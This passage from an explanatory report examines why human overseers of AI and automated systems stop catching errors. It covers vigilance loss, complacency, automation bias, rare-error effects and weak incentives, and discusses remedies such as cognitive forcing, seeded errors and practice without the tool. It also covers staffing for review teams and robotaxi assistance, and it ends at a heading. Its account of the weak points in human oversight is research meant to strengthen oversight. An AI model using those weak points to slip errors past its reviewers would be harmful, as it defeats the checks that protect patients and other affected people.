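where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a radiologist's hit rate drops from 80% to 70% during a shift. If her false-alarm rate also drops, from 5% to 2.5%, d′ stays at about 2.5, so she has only become more reluctant to object. If her false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ falls to about 2.2, and she really has become worse at recognising errors.

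Klein and Feltmate describe how the evidence has shifted back and forth. Most studies up to the 1970s found growing reluctance and no loss of sensitivity. Then, in 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in many recent experiments raise almost no false alarms. A rate near zero can't fall much further, so growing reluctance can look like lost sensitivity. People may also look away or daydream and miss everything for a while. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured losses are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

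Making reporting easier might help an employer hear from an overseer who has seen something odd but become reluctant to report it, but it won't help if the overseer was daydreaming and noticed nothing.

These experiments apply better to someone watching a live system than to a radiologist reading scans. The double step on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, while a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when signals remain visible. The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a closer match. She was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, recounts the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and notes that investigators also faulted Uber's system for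 doing too little to ensure that she kept watching the road.

Vigilance also tends to recover after a rest, so lost vigilance can explain lapses at the end of a shift, but probably not approvals that become routine over months.

### People stop watching consistent automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated every ten minutes between a low share and a high one for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with consistent automation were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

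An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992) by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The consistent automation caught 14 of them for half of its group and 9 for the other half. People with variable automation soon caught over 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while the consistent group caught far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without repairing anything. The consistent group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

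The consistent group did about equally badly whether the automation missed two malfunctions in each block or seven. If people had ignored the gauges because the automation was good, those with the worse version should have watched more closely. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed idea of a machine when they first use it, and have little reason to revise it if the machine's reliability never changes. But the experiment divided only 24 people among four patterns of reliability, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two versions.

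Complacency also depended on having other things to do. In the 1993 experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Radiologists rarely have only one task, because they also write reports and answer the phone. And a tool that misses a steady 16% of haemorrhages behaves much like the consistent automation in the experiments.

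Experience may not keep an overseer from approving by habit. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Advice displaces other evidence

A complacent overseer doesn't look at the evidence, while one with automation bias may have it in front of her and follow the machine anyway. Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, where she does nothing about a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or an error of commission, where she follows bad advice despite signs that it is wrong.

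In the best-known experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999; described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). Half had help from a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had its help performed worse than those who relied on their instruments alone.

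A related study, *Automation*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. The aid, not general carelessness, caused the omission errors. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly. Averages can therefore mislead employers. If the aid usually works, overall performance may rise after they introduce it, even though staff have become worse at catching its failures.

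Professionals using newer tools have shown the same bias as the students. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices got significantly worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

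Because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, these experiments show that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a hospital where the tool is usually right. A different problem arises when the tool is almost always right.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When tools appeared only rarely, people became "disturbingly inaccurate" at finding them. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as hits, so people seem to want stronger evidence before reporting a target. They also give up sooner when they don't find anything.

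The effect can be very large. In a game that asked players to look for 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

An overseer of a good AI system may be looking for something just as rare. Suppose she reviews 200 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. In a five-day week she reviews 1,000 outputs and meets one error on average. In more than a third of weeks she meets none:

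0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

Each kind of error is rarer still. If the system makes five kinds equally often, she will come across each one about once every five weeks.

This means that making the AI system more accurate can help less than expected. Suppose a system improves from one error in 50 outputs to one in 1,000, and the overseer's hit rate falls from 92% to 27%, as in the game. For every 10,000 outputs, the number of errors drops from 200 to 10, a twentieth of what it was. But the number that get past her drops only from 16 to about 7. The new system is still clearly better, but the overseer now contributes much less to its safety. (A game is only a rough guide to professional work, and an AI system's errors are less uniform than a set of illegal items.)

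People given a chance to correct their last response can catch many of their own mistakes, which suggests that some of these misses happen because people see the target but answer too quickly.

Rarity may also explain part of the decline during a long watch. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 earlier studies, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, suggested that people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. If so, an overseer who objects less often after her first few weeks may partly be adjusting to a system that rarely errs.

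### Why skipping checks can be rational

Suppose the same overseer is deciding how much time to spend on each check. If an error gets past her, she will have to spend time dealing with the consequences. The time that a check saves her, on average, is

value of a check = error rate × hit rate × time a missed error costs her.

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, her checks catch 80% of errors, and each missed error costs her an hour, this comes to

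0.001 × 0.8 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.9 seconds.

So any check that takes more than about three seconds uses more of her time than it saves. A 30-second check would be worthwhile only if a missed error lost her more than ten hours, or if about one output in 100 were wrong.

Even three seconds is probably too generous. If only half of the missed errors are ever traced back to her, the value falls to about 1.4 seconds. Careful checking also leads to mistaken objections. Suppose she wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs and has to spend five minutes justifying each rejection. That costs her

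0.999 × 0.01 × 300 seconds ≈ 3.0 seconds

per output, which cancels out the entire benefit. From her point of view, even an instant check would then be slightly worse than none.

The same check is worth much more to the people whom the errors harm. If a missed error harms patients and the hospital as much as losing 1,000 hours would, the check is worth 48 minutes to them. Most of that harm falls on others rather than the overseer, so she can act sensibly for herself while the hospital gets far too little checking.

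The incentive to check also depends heavily on how accurate the system is. The head-CT tool in the comparison with trainees was wrong on about 7% of scans. With the other assumptions unchanged, checking its output is worth about 200 seconds of the radiologist's time, so she has good reason to look properly. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 1 in 1,000 scans, most of that reason disappears.

Few overseers do this arithmetic, and many care about patients for reasons unrelated to their own time, but they can still learn from experience to skip checks. Skipping a check saves time immediately and almost never has a visible consequence. An overseer who approved everything in the example above would be right 99.9% of the time.

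This can't be the whole explanation for habitual approval. In the experiment with 24 adults, people with consistent automation did badly even when it missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so they had plenty to gain from watching it. Their divided attention seems to have mattered more than any calculation about whether to watch it.

Employers' interests also influence what overseers approve. The EDPS describes field experiments in which the European Commission's research centre tested how well 1,400 professionals override biased AI recommendations in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

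### Approvals in public services

Evidence from real workplaces shows that overseers often go along with automated decisions, but their reasons are harder to identify. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser under such a manager could have examined every case closely, disagreed with many of the classifications and still approved them all.

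In 2017, police officers in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may be, but frequent agreement alone doesn't show bias, because officers would also have agreed often with a tool that was usually correct.

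Australia's "Robodebt" scheme provides stronger evidence, because investigations found out what staff did instead of inferring it from an approval rate. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

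Review times can help but are also ambiguous. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge material that an automated system has flagged. The EDPS points out that different judgements need different amounts of time. A moment is enough to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. (How many such decisions a person can make in a day is a separate question.)

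### What a high approval rate can prove

A high approval rate could come from a good system, a careless overseer or both. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two people review them all. One checks carefully, while the other rejects one in 20 at random, without looking, to appear to be checking.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 40 | 2 or 3 |
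| Good outputs rejected (of 950) | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

The two reviewers have identical approval rates, but the careful one lets through 10 wrong outputs and the other lets through about 47. Likewise, a programmer who approves 95% of a coding agent's requests may be paying close attention, because most of them may be unobjectionable requests to read a file or run a test.

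An approval rate becomes much more informative when somebody knows the system's true error rate. Every error that the overseer catches is one of her rejections, so

hit rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / error rate.

If 7% of a head-CT tool's outputs are wrong and a radiologist approves 99% of all its outputs, she can catch at most about 14% of the errors. That would be strong evidence that her oversight is failing, but it wouldn't show why. If only 0.1% of the outputs are wrong, she could reject every error and still approve 99%. A high approval rate is therefore a serious warning sign when a system is known to be poor, but nearly meaningless when it is very good.

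To tell whether an overseer approves outputs because the system is good or because she is rubber-stamping, an employer would first need a blind random audit, as for head CT, to estimate the system's error rate and the overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The employer could also watch how her rejections change after an update. If the update doubles the error rate, an attentive overseer should reject more outputs, while one who approves by habit will carry on as before. Records of whether she opens the images and whether she spends longer on difficult cases would help too.

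Planted errors would measure her hit rate more directly, but they have to be rare. Overseers miss many errors because errors are rare, so if the employer makes one output in 20 wrong, she will probably look more vigilant than she normally is. Planting one error per 1,000 outputs would be more realistic. But at 200 outputs a day, it would take 50 weeks to plant 50 errors, so the employer would have to combine results from many overseers.

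If the hit rate turns out to be low, further comparisons could help to identify the cause.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | The start and end of a shift | Her hit rate falls during the shift and recovers after a break |
| Complacency | Times when she has other tasks and times when she doesn't | She misses more when she has other tasks |
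| Automation bias | The same cases with and without the AI's output | She gets cases right alone but wrong after seeing a bad output |
| Rarity | Periods with more and fewer planted errors | She misses a larger share when errors are rarer |
| Weak incentives | Weeks before and after a change in what a missed error or a mistaken objection costs her | She checks more once checking pays |

Overseers may approve by habit for several reasons at once. A radiologist on a night shift is tired, has other work to do and is checking a tool that is usually right, so comparing day and night shifts wouldn't show which of these matters most. The employer would have to change one condition at a time, for example by hiding the tool's output on randomly chosen scans until she has recorded her own reading.

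## What keeps overseers engaged and skilled

To stop its radiologists from following the CT tool by habit, a hospital could try hiding the tool's answer until they have given their own, having the tool explain its flags, making the work more interesting, or mixing known errors into the scans so that there is always something to find. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly in short sessions, but habits form over months. Radiologists can also lose skill as well as attention. After relying on the tool for years, a radiologist may look carefully at a thin bleed and no longer recognise it.

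### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that pushes a person to think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three. The first asked for the person's own decision and let her revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The second showed the suggestion only if she clicked a button, and the third made her wait 30 seconds for it.

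The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals online and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the main ingredient wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
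|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI did far better. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI in these cases.

Forcing may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. The two groups with AI did about equally well overall, but the forcing group did better on the questions the AI got wrong, so it must have done slightly worse on the rest (roughly 67% against 72%). This gap could be chance. If it is real, the same figures imply that with an AI that is wrong in only 2% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 71% to 66%. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong AI did more than ten times as much harm as the person's other mistakes.

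Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who get little enjoyment from effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, so it may help least with the overseers who need it most.

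Teaching people to slow down on their own isn't reliable either. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after training about cognitive errors. But in another study, medical students who learned forcing strategies made as many errors as before.

People also tend to dislike being slowed down. Participants in the meal experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that doctors and lawyers may accept this friction, but that users typically abandon such systems in routine work. An overseer who can't abandon the system could still enter a quick guess just to see the AI's answer. A hospital could detect this by checking whether radiologists' first answers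 become less accurate over time.

Even an overseer who thinks hard can make decisions worse if the AI is better than she is. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (2025) by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues. The In-Mind article suggests that people override accurate systems because they feel responsible for the decision, want to contribute, and underestimate how good the AI is. It proposes showing confidence as low, medium or high, telling people what the AI is bad at, and sending them only cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. These ideas need testing, especially since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence scores. Meanwhile, forcing is a safer choice for tasks like reading head CT scans, where the trainees were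 more accurate than the software.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations are supposed to help overseers see where the AI went wrong. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A CT tool that outlines suspected bleeds meets this condition when it flags a scan, because the radiologist can check the outlined spot in seconds. When the tool marks a scan as clear, it outlines nothing, so the radiologist has to read the whole scan as she would without the tool to find any bleed it missed.

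The meal experiment shows how easily people overlook an omission. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list left out the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet only 8% of answers were right among participants who saw the explanation immediately.

Explanations did better in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one meant to make people think, or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more. A likely reason is that these tasks are easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm a path's length by adding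 up its steps.

In other settings, as Green warned, an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led people to reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. That is encouraging, but overseers who already disagree with the model need the least help.

The AI could provide evidence instead of a justification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. It also describes a proposal, Evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. A radiologist would have evidence to check even on a scan that looks clear, but she would have more to read on every scan.

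### Changing the work itself

None of this makes a dull job more interesting. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months to find out whether a better interface could (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). Part of the tutors' job was to read anonymised conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and to comment on at least five a week.

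The tutors found this repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. They gave inconsistent feedback because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. For the first eight weeks the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them to change the assistant.

In week 9, the researchers added five features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share odd ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. They also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had said so far. Over roughly the last three weeks, the tutors valued filtering and sharing most. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still doubted that their work mattered,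 and all but one rated it the same as before or worse for connecting with other people.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the new features from those of the semester ending. It followed how the tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The filter might even have led them to catch fewer, because they used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and a serious mistake can occur in a boring one. An employer could avoid this by letting overseers choose half of their cases and assigning the rest at random.

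Faas and colleagues draw a more general conclusion that seems right: an interface can show overseers how their judgements differ, but it can't determine what counts as an error. Somebody with authority over the system has to decide that and make sure overseers' reports lead to changes the overseers can see.

The tutors also wanted to review similar conversations in groups. This would reduce repetition, but a summary of fifty conversations could leave out the one bad answer. Narayanan and Feigh (2026) examine this kind of choice in *Designing for oversight*, an empirical study of how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect people who supervise decision-making teams.

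Other researchers have tried to strengthen the overseer's motives. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes group sessions for practising ethical judgement. Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots between June and December 2024, with a company, a team of researchers and a class of students. Participants read about an AI application, then wrote down the risk they found most serious and one way to reduce it. They read their answers aloud in a circle without discussing them, and each person picked out one of someone else's recommendations.

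Sessions like this take few resources and could help a team notice a risk that nobody is watching for. But the participants discussed a scenario rather than overseeing a live system, so the pilots can't show that anyone became a better overseer. The method also draws on virtue ethics, which holds that people acquire virtues through regular practice, so by that standard a single session wouldn't be enough.

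Employers can pay overseers to be careful, but research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, suggests that motivating overseers may become harder and more expensive as AI systems become more reliable. A bonus for catching errors is a weak incentive when there are hardly any errors to catch.

### Seeded errors

One answer to this is for employers to mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the stream of real outputs. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener has decided, the software shows that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag itself as usual.

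Seeding makes errors less rare and gives overseers a better reason to look for them. Consider again the overseer who reviews 200 outputs a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, and for whom a check is worth only about three seconds of her own time. Suppose her employer adds one seeded error per 100 outputs, and missing one costs her an hour of retraining, as much as a real error would cost her. A check is now worth

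0.011 × 0.8 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 32 seconds.

She also meets about two errors a day instead of one a week, so she is less likely to stop expecting them.

Experimental evidence suggests that seeding errors can help. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most had little success, but short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and people learned immediately whether they had been right. Afterwards, people remained more willing to report rare targets but were no better at telling them from other objects, so an employer who seeds errors should expect more false alarms as well as more hits.

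Seeded errors also measure the overseer's hit rate, because the employer knows where they all are, but it is hard to plant enough of them for a precise estimate. If she catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate is about 44–97%, so she could be catching nearly all errors or missing more than half. If she catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71–87%. At two seeded errors a day, planting 100 takes ten five-day weeks.

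Changes over time are even harder to measure. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the employer would need about 290 seeded errors before the fall and 290 after. Few employers could plant that many for one person, so they would mostly have to judge teams rather than individuals.

Frequent planted errors make an overseer more vigilant than usual. This doesn't matter if the employer keeps planting them, because the extra vigilance is then the purpose and the measured hit rate reflects the conditions in which she always works.

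Seeded cases take up little of reviewers' time. If one scan in 50 is seeded and takes as long to read as any other, radiologists spend 2% of their reading time on seeded scans. The bigger problem is that a seeded case could have real consequences. Software would have to intercept the radiologist's response before it reached a patient's record or triggered treatment. For an AI agent, the planted action would have to run in a simulation, so that approving it by mistake did no harm.

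Secret tests can also damage trust, and overseers may resent them, especially if managers use the results to punish people. Someone who has seen hundreds of fake errors may also assume that a real one is fake and respond slowly. An employer can reduce both problems by telling staff that the tests exist, using the results for training, and requiring the same response to every error until the software reveals whether it was real.

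Finally, people may learn to recognise the seeded errors. A hospital has a limited supply of old scans that the tool got wrong, and a radiologist may remember one or notice that it came from a different scanner. She would then catch more seeded errors without catching any more real ones. To check for this, the hospital could ask her to guess whether the error was planted each time she objects to an output. If she guesses correctly more often than chance, the hospital needs new cases. It could also compare her hit rates on new cases, reused cases, and real errors that a blind audit finds. Seeded errors can't show how well she would catch a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

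### How skills fade

Every remedy so far assumes that the overseer can recognise an error when she looks at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation in industrial plants undermines this ability. The machine does the routine work, and the operator takes over only when something unusual happens. She then needs more skill than before but has had less practice. The first generation of operators can cope because they once ran the plant by hand, but their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

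The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined procedures that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, which had begun using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

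This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, and hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI to prompt them, which could be easier to reverse.

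*The vicious circles of skill erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of lost skill, though only a single one. An accounting firm had used software to automate the accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. When it stopped using the software, it found that its accountants could no longer do the work properly. Relying on the software had made them less aware of what they were doing, less careful to keep up their skills and less inclined to check the results, which made them rely on it more. Neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed, because nothing tested the skill while the software was in use.

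Losing expertise probably also makes people easier to mislead. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. Experience therefore offered partial protection, which an organisation could gradually lose without seeing any change in its everyday results.

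New staff who rely on AI may never develop the skills they need to oversee it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain ideas tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial covered one short task and doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year.

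### Practice without the AI

The obvious remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short time each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She also pointed out that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

Evidence from aviation suggests that mental skills need the most practice. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This is a concern for overseers, whose work is almost entirely mental.

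In head CT, practice without the tool can also serve as cognitive forcing. The hospital could hide the tool's output on one scan in ten until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, then show it to her so that the patient benefits from both. If she reads 60 scans a day and each unaided reading takes two extra minutes, this adds 12 minutes to her day. The hospital would also get a running record of how well she reads without help, which the accounting firm lacked.

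Practice takes much more time when the AI does the whole job. To stay in practice, an engineer who oversees a coding agent would have to write software that the agent could have written in minutes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may lose the feel for a strategic omission. An employer can't spare the time to maintain every skill in such jobs, so it has to decide which ones oversight depends on. *Position* (2026) proposes defining a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding of a task that a person must retain to oversee it meaningfully. This is a sensible aim, but someone would have to set the threshold separately for each job and find a way to test it.

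For now, practice without AI is the best remedy for skill loss, because it is the only one that directly replaces the practice lost to automation. None of these studies shows how much practice is enough. Trainees probably need far more than one case in ten, since they are learning a skill and not just maintaining it.

### What a trial over a year or more would have to measure

Few of the studies lasted long enough to test whether a remedy keeps working. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to complete five writing tasks. The tutors used their new interface for about three weeks, and the colonoscopy study compared two periods of three months. Faas and colleagues cite a notable exception, a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology, which reported that mastery and autonomy deteriorated.

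A better trial would randomly assign whole departments, because colleagues would soon tell each other about the seeded errors. Some departments would use the AI tool as usual, some would judge a share of cases before seeing the tool's output, and others would receive seeded errors. A fourth group would work without the tool, if that were ethical, so that researchers could distinguish skill loss from the effects of busier wards or sicker patients.

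The researchers would need to measure hit rates and false-alarm rates at the start and then every few months, using the same small number of planted errors in every group with the tool. Results from the first month could be misleading because almost any change may make people more attentive for a while. With one planted error a week per radiologist, each group would need at least 25 radiologists to reach 290 planted errors in 12 weeks, and probably more because results from the same person or department aren't independent.

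To test skill separately, the radiologists would read a new set of scans without the tool every three months. Each set would be matched for difficulty and include the kinds of bleed that the tool tends to miss. The researchers should report trainees' results on their own, because older staff could keep a department's average steady while the trainees failed to learn.

The researchers would also have to record the drawbacks of each remedy, including extra reading time, delays to patients, mistaken overrides and staff who leave. They could use interface logs to check whether staff had started to enter careless first answers or had learned to recognise the planted errors. After a year, they could withdraw the remedies from half of the departments. If hit rates there stayed high, the remedies would have built a lasting habit, and if they fell, the hospital would have to keep the remedies in place.

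## How many AI systems can people oversee?

Even an alert, skilled overseer has limited time in a shift. Employers will want each person to oversee more systems as those systems improve, so they need a way to estimate how many one person can handle. That number depends on how often the systems require attention, how long each case takes, and whether cases tend to arrive at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

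Researchers who study how one person can supervise several robots call the number she can serve her fan-out. Suppose each robot works by itself for N minutes (its neglect time) before it needs help, and helping it takes I minutes (the interaction time). While one robot works alone, she has N minutes to help others, which is enough for N/I of them. Adding the first robot gives

fan-out = N/I + 1.

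If each robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can serve 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. Each robot's cycle lasts 12 minutes, and six robots need 12 minutes of help per cycle, so the person is never idle.

This works only if the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, several will sometimes need her at once, and some will have to wait. If the working and helping times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a robot waits almost three minutes on average before she starts to help it. The six robots then spend about a third of their time stopped, although she is busy only 81% of the time.

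The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. If she needs 30 seconds to work out what a robot was doing before she can help it, each interaction takes 2.5 minutes and her fan-out drops to five. Finally, the formula doesn't account for simultaneous failures. If a network fault stops all six robots at once, the last one waits ten minutes for help.

The formula's most serious limitation for oversight is its assumption that a robot stops and signals when it needs help. An AI tool that makes mistakes without signalling them has an infinite neglect time, so under the formula one person could oversee any number of such tools. Fan-out therefore measures how many systems a person can assist, but the number she can check depends on how many of their outputs she has time to examine.

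### How many reviewers a team needs

The same reasoning applies to a team that reviews cases escalated by AI agents. Suppose a company runs 60 agents, each agent escalates two cases an hour, and a case takes 1.5 minutes to review. The work adds up to

60 × 2 × 1.5 = 180 minutes per hour,

which keeps three reviewers completely busy. If the company wants them to be busy at most 70% of the time, it needs 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3 reviewers, so it has to employ five. The table shows why the spare time matters, assuming that cases arrive at random and everyone works from one queue.

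| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 75% | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 11 seconds |

Five reviewers can still fall behind. Suppose a fault in a service that all the agents use triples the escalations to 360 an hour. The reviewers can handle only 200, so after an hour 160 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait about 48 minutes. Once escalations return to normal, clearing the backlog takes two hours. The reviewers could keep up during the surge by spending 50 seconds on each case instead of 90, but this would encourage rubber-stamping when something has clearly gone wrong.

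The workload can also rise permanently. If a firm's developers use 60% of their available review time to check code, and coding agents then double the amount of code, the developers would need 120% of that time. The firm would have to find more reviewers, release less code or check some of it less carefully. AI monitors can filter the cases first, but reviewers then depend on the monitors to pass on the right ones.

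### What robotaxi companies disclose

Robotaxis provide some of the few published staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. The assistants answer questions that a car sends, and the car can reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously.

This ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 people working constantly could give 12,600 answers an hour. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the team could answer a question about every two miles. But the ratio would be the same if the cars sent a question every 20 miles and most assistants were waiting for an emergency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies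 it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people step in.

The quality of the answers matters as well as their speed. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a case in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

Companies also have to decide what a vehicle does when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe without an answer, which might mean pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In a letter to the senator who received Aurora's responses, Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies. These are good designs for ordinary conditions, but they don't guarantee that a fleet can cope when many vehicles need an answer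 at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

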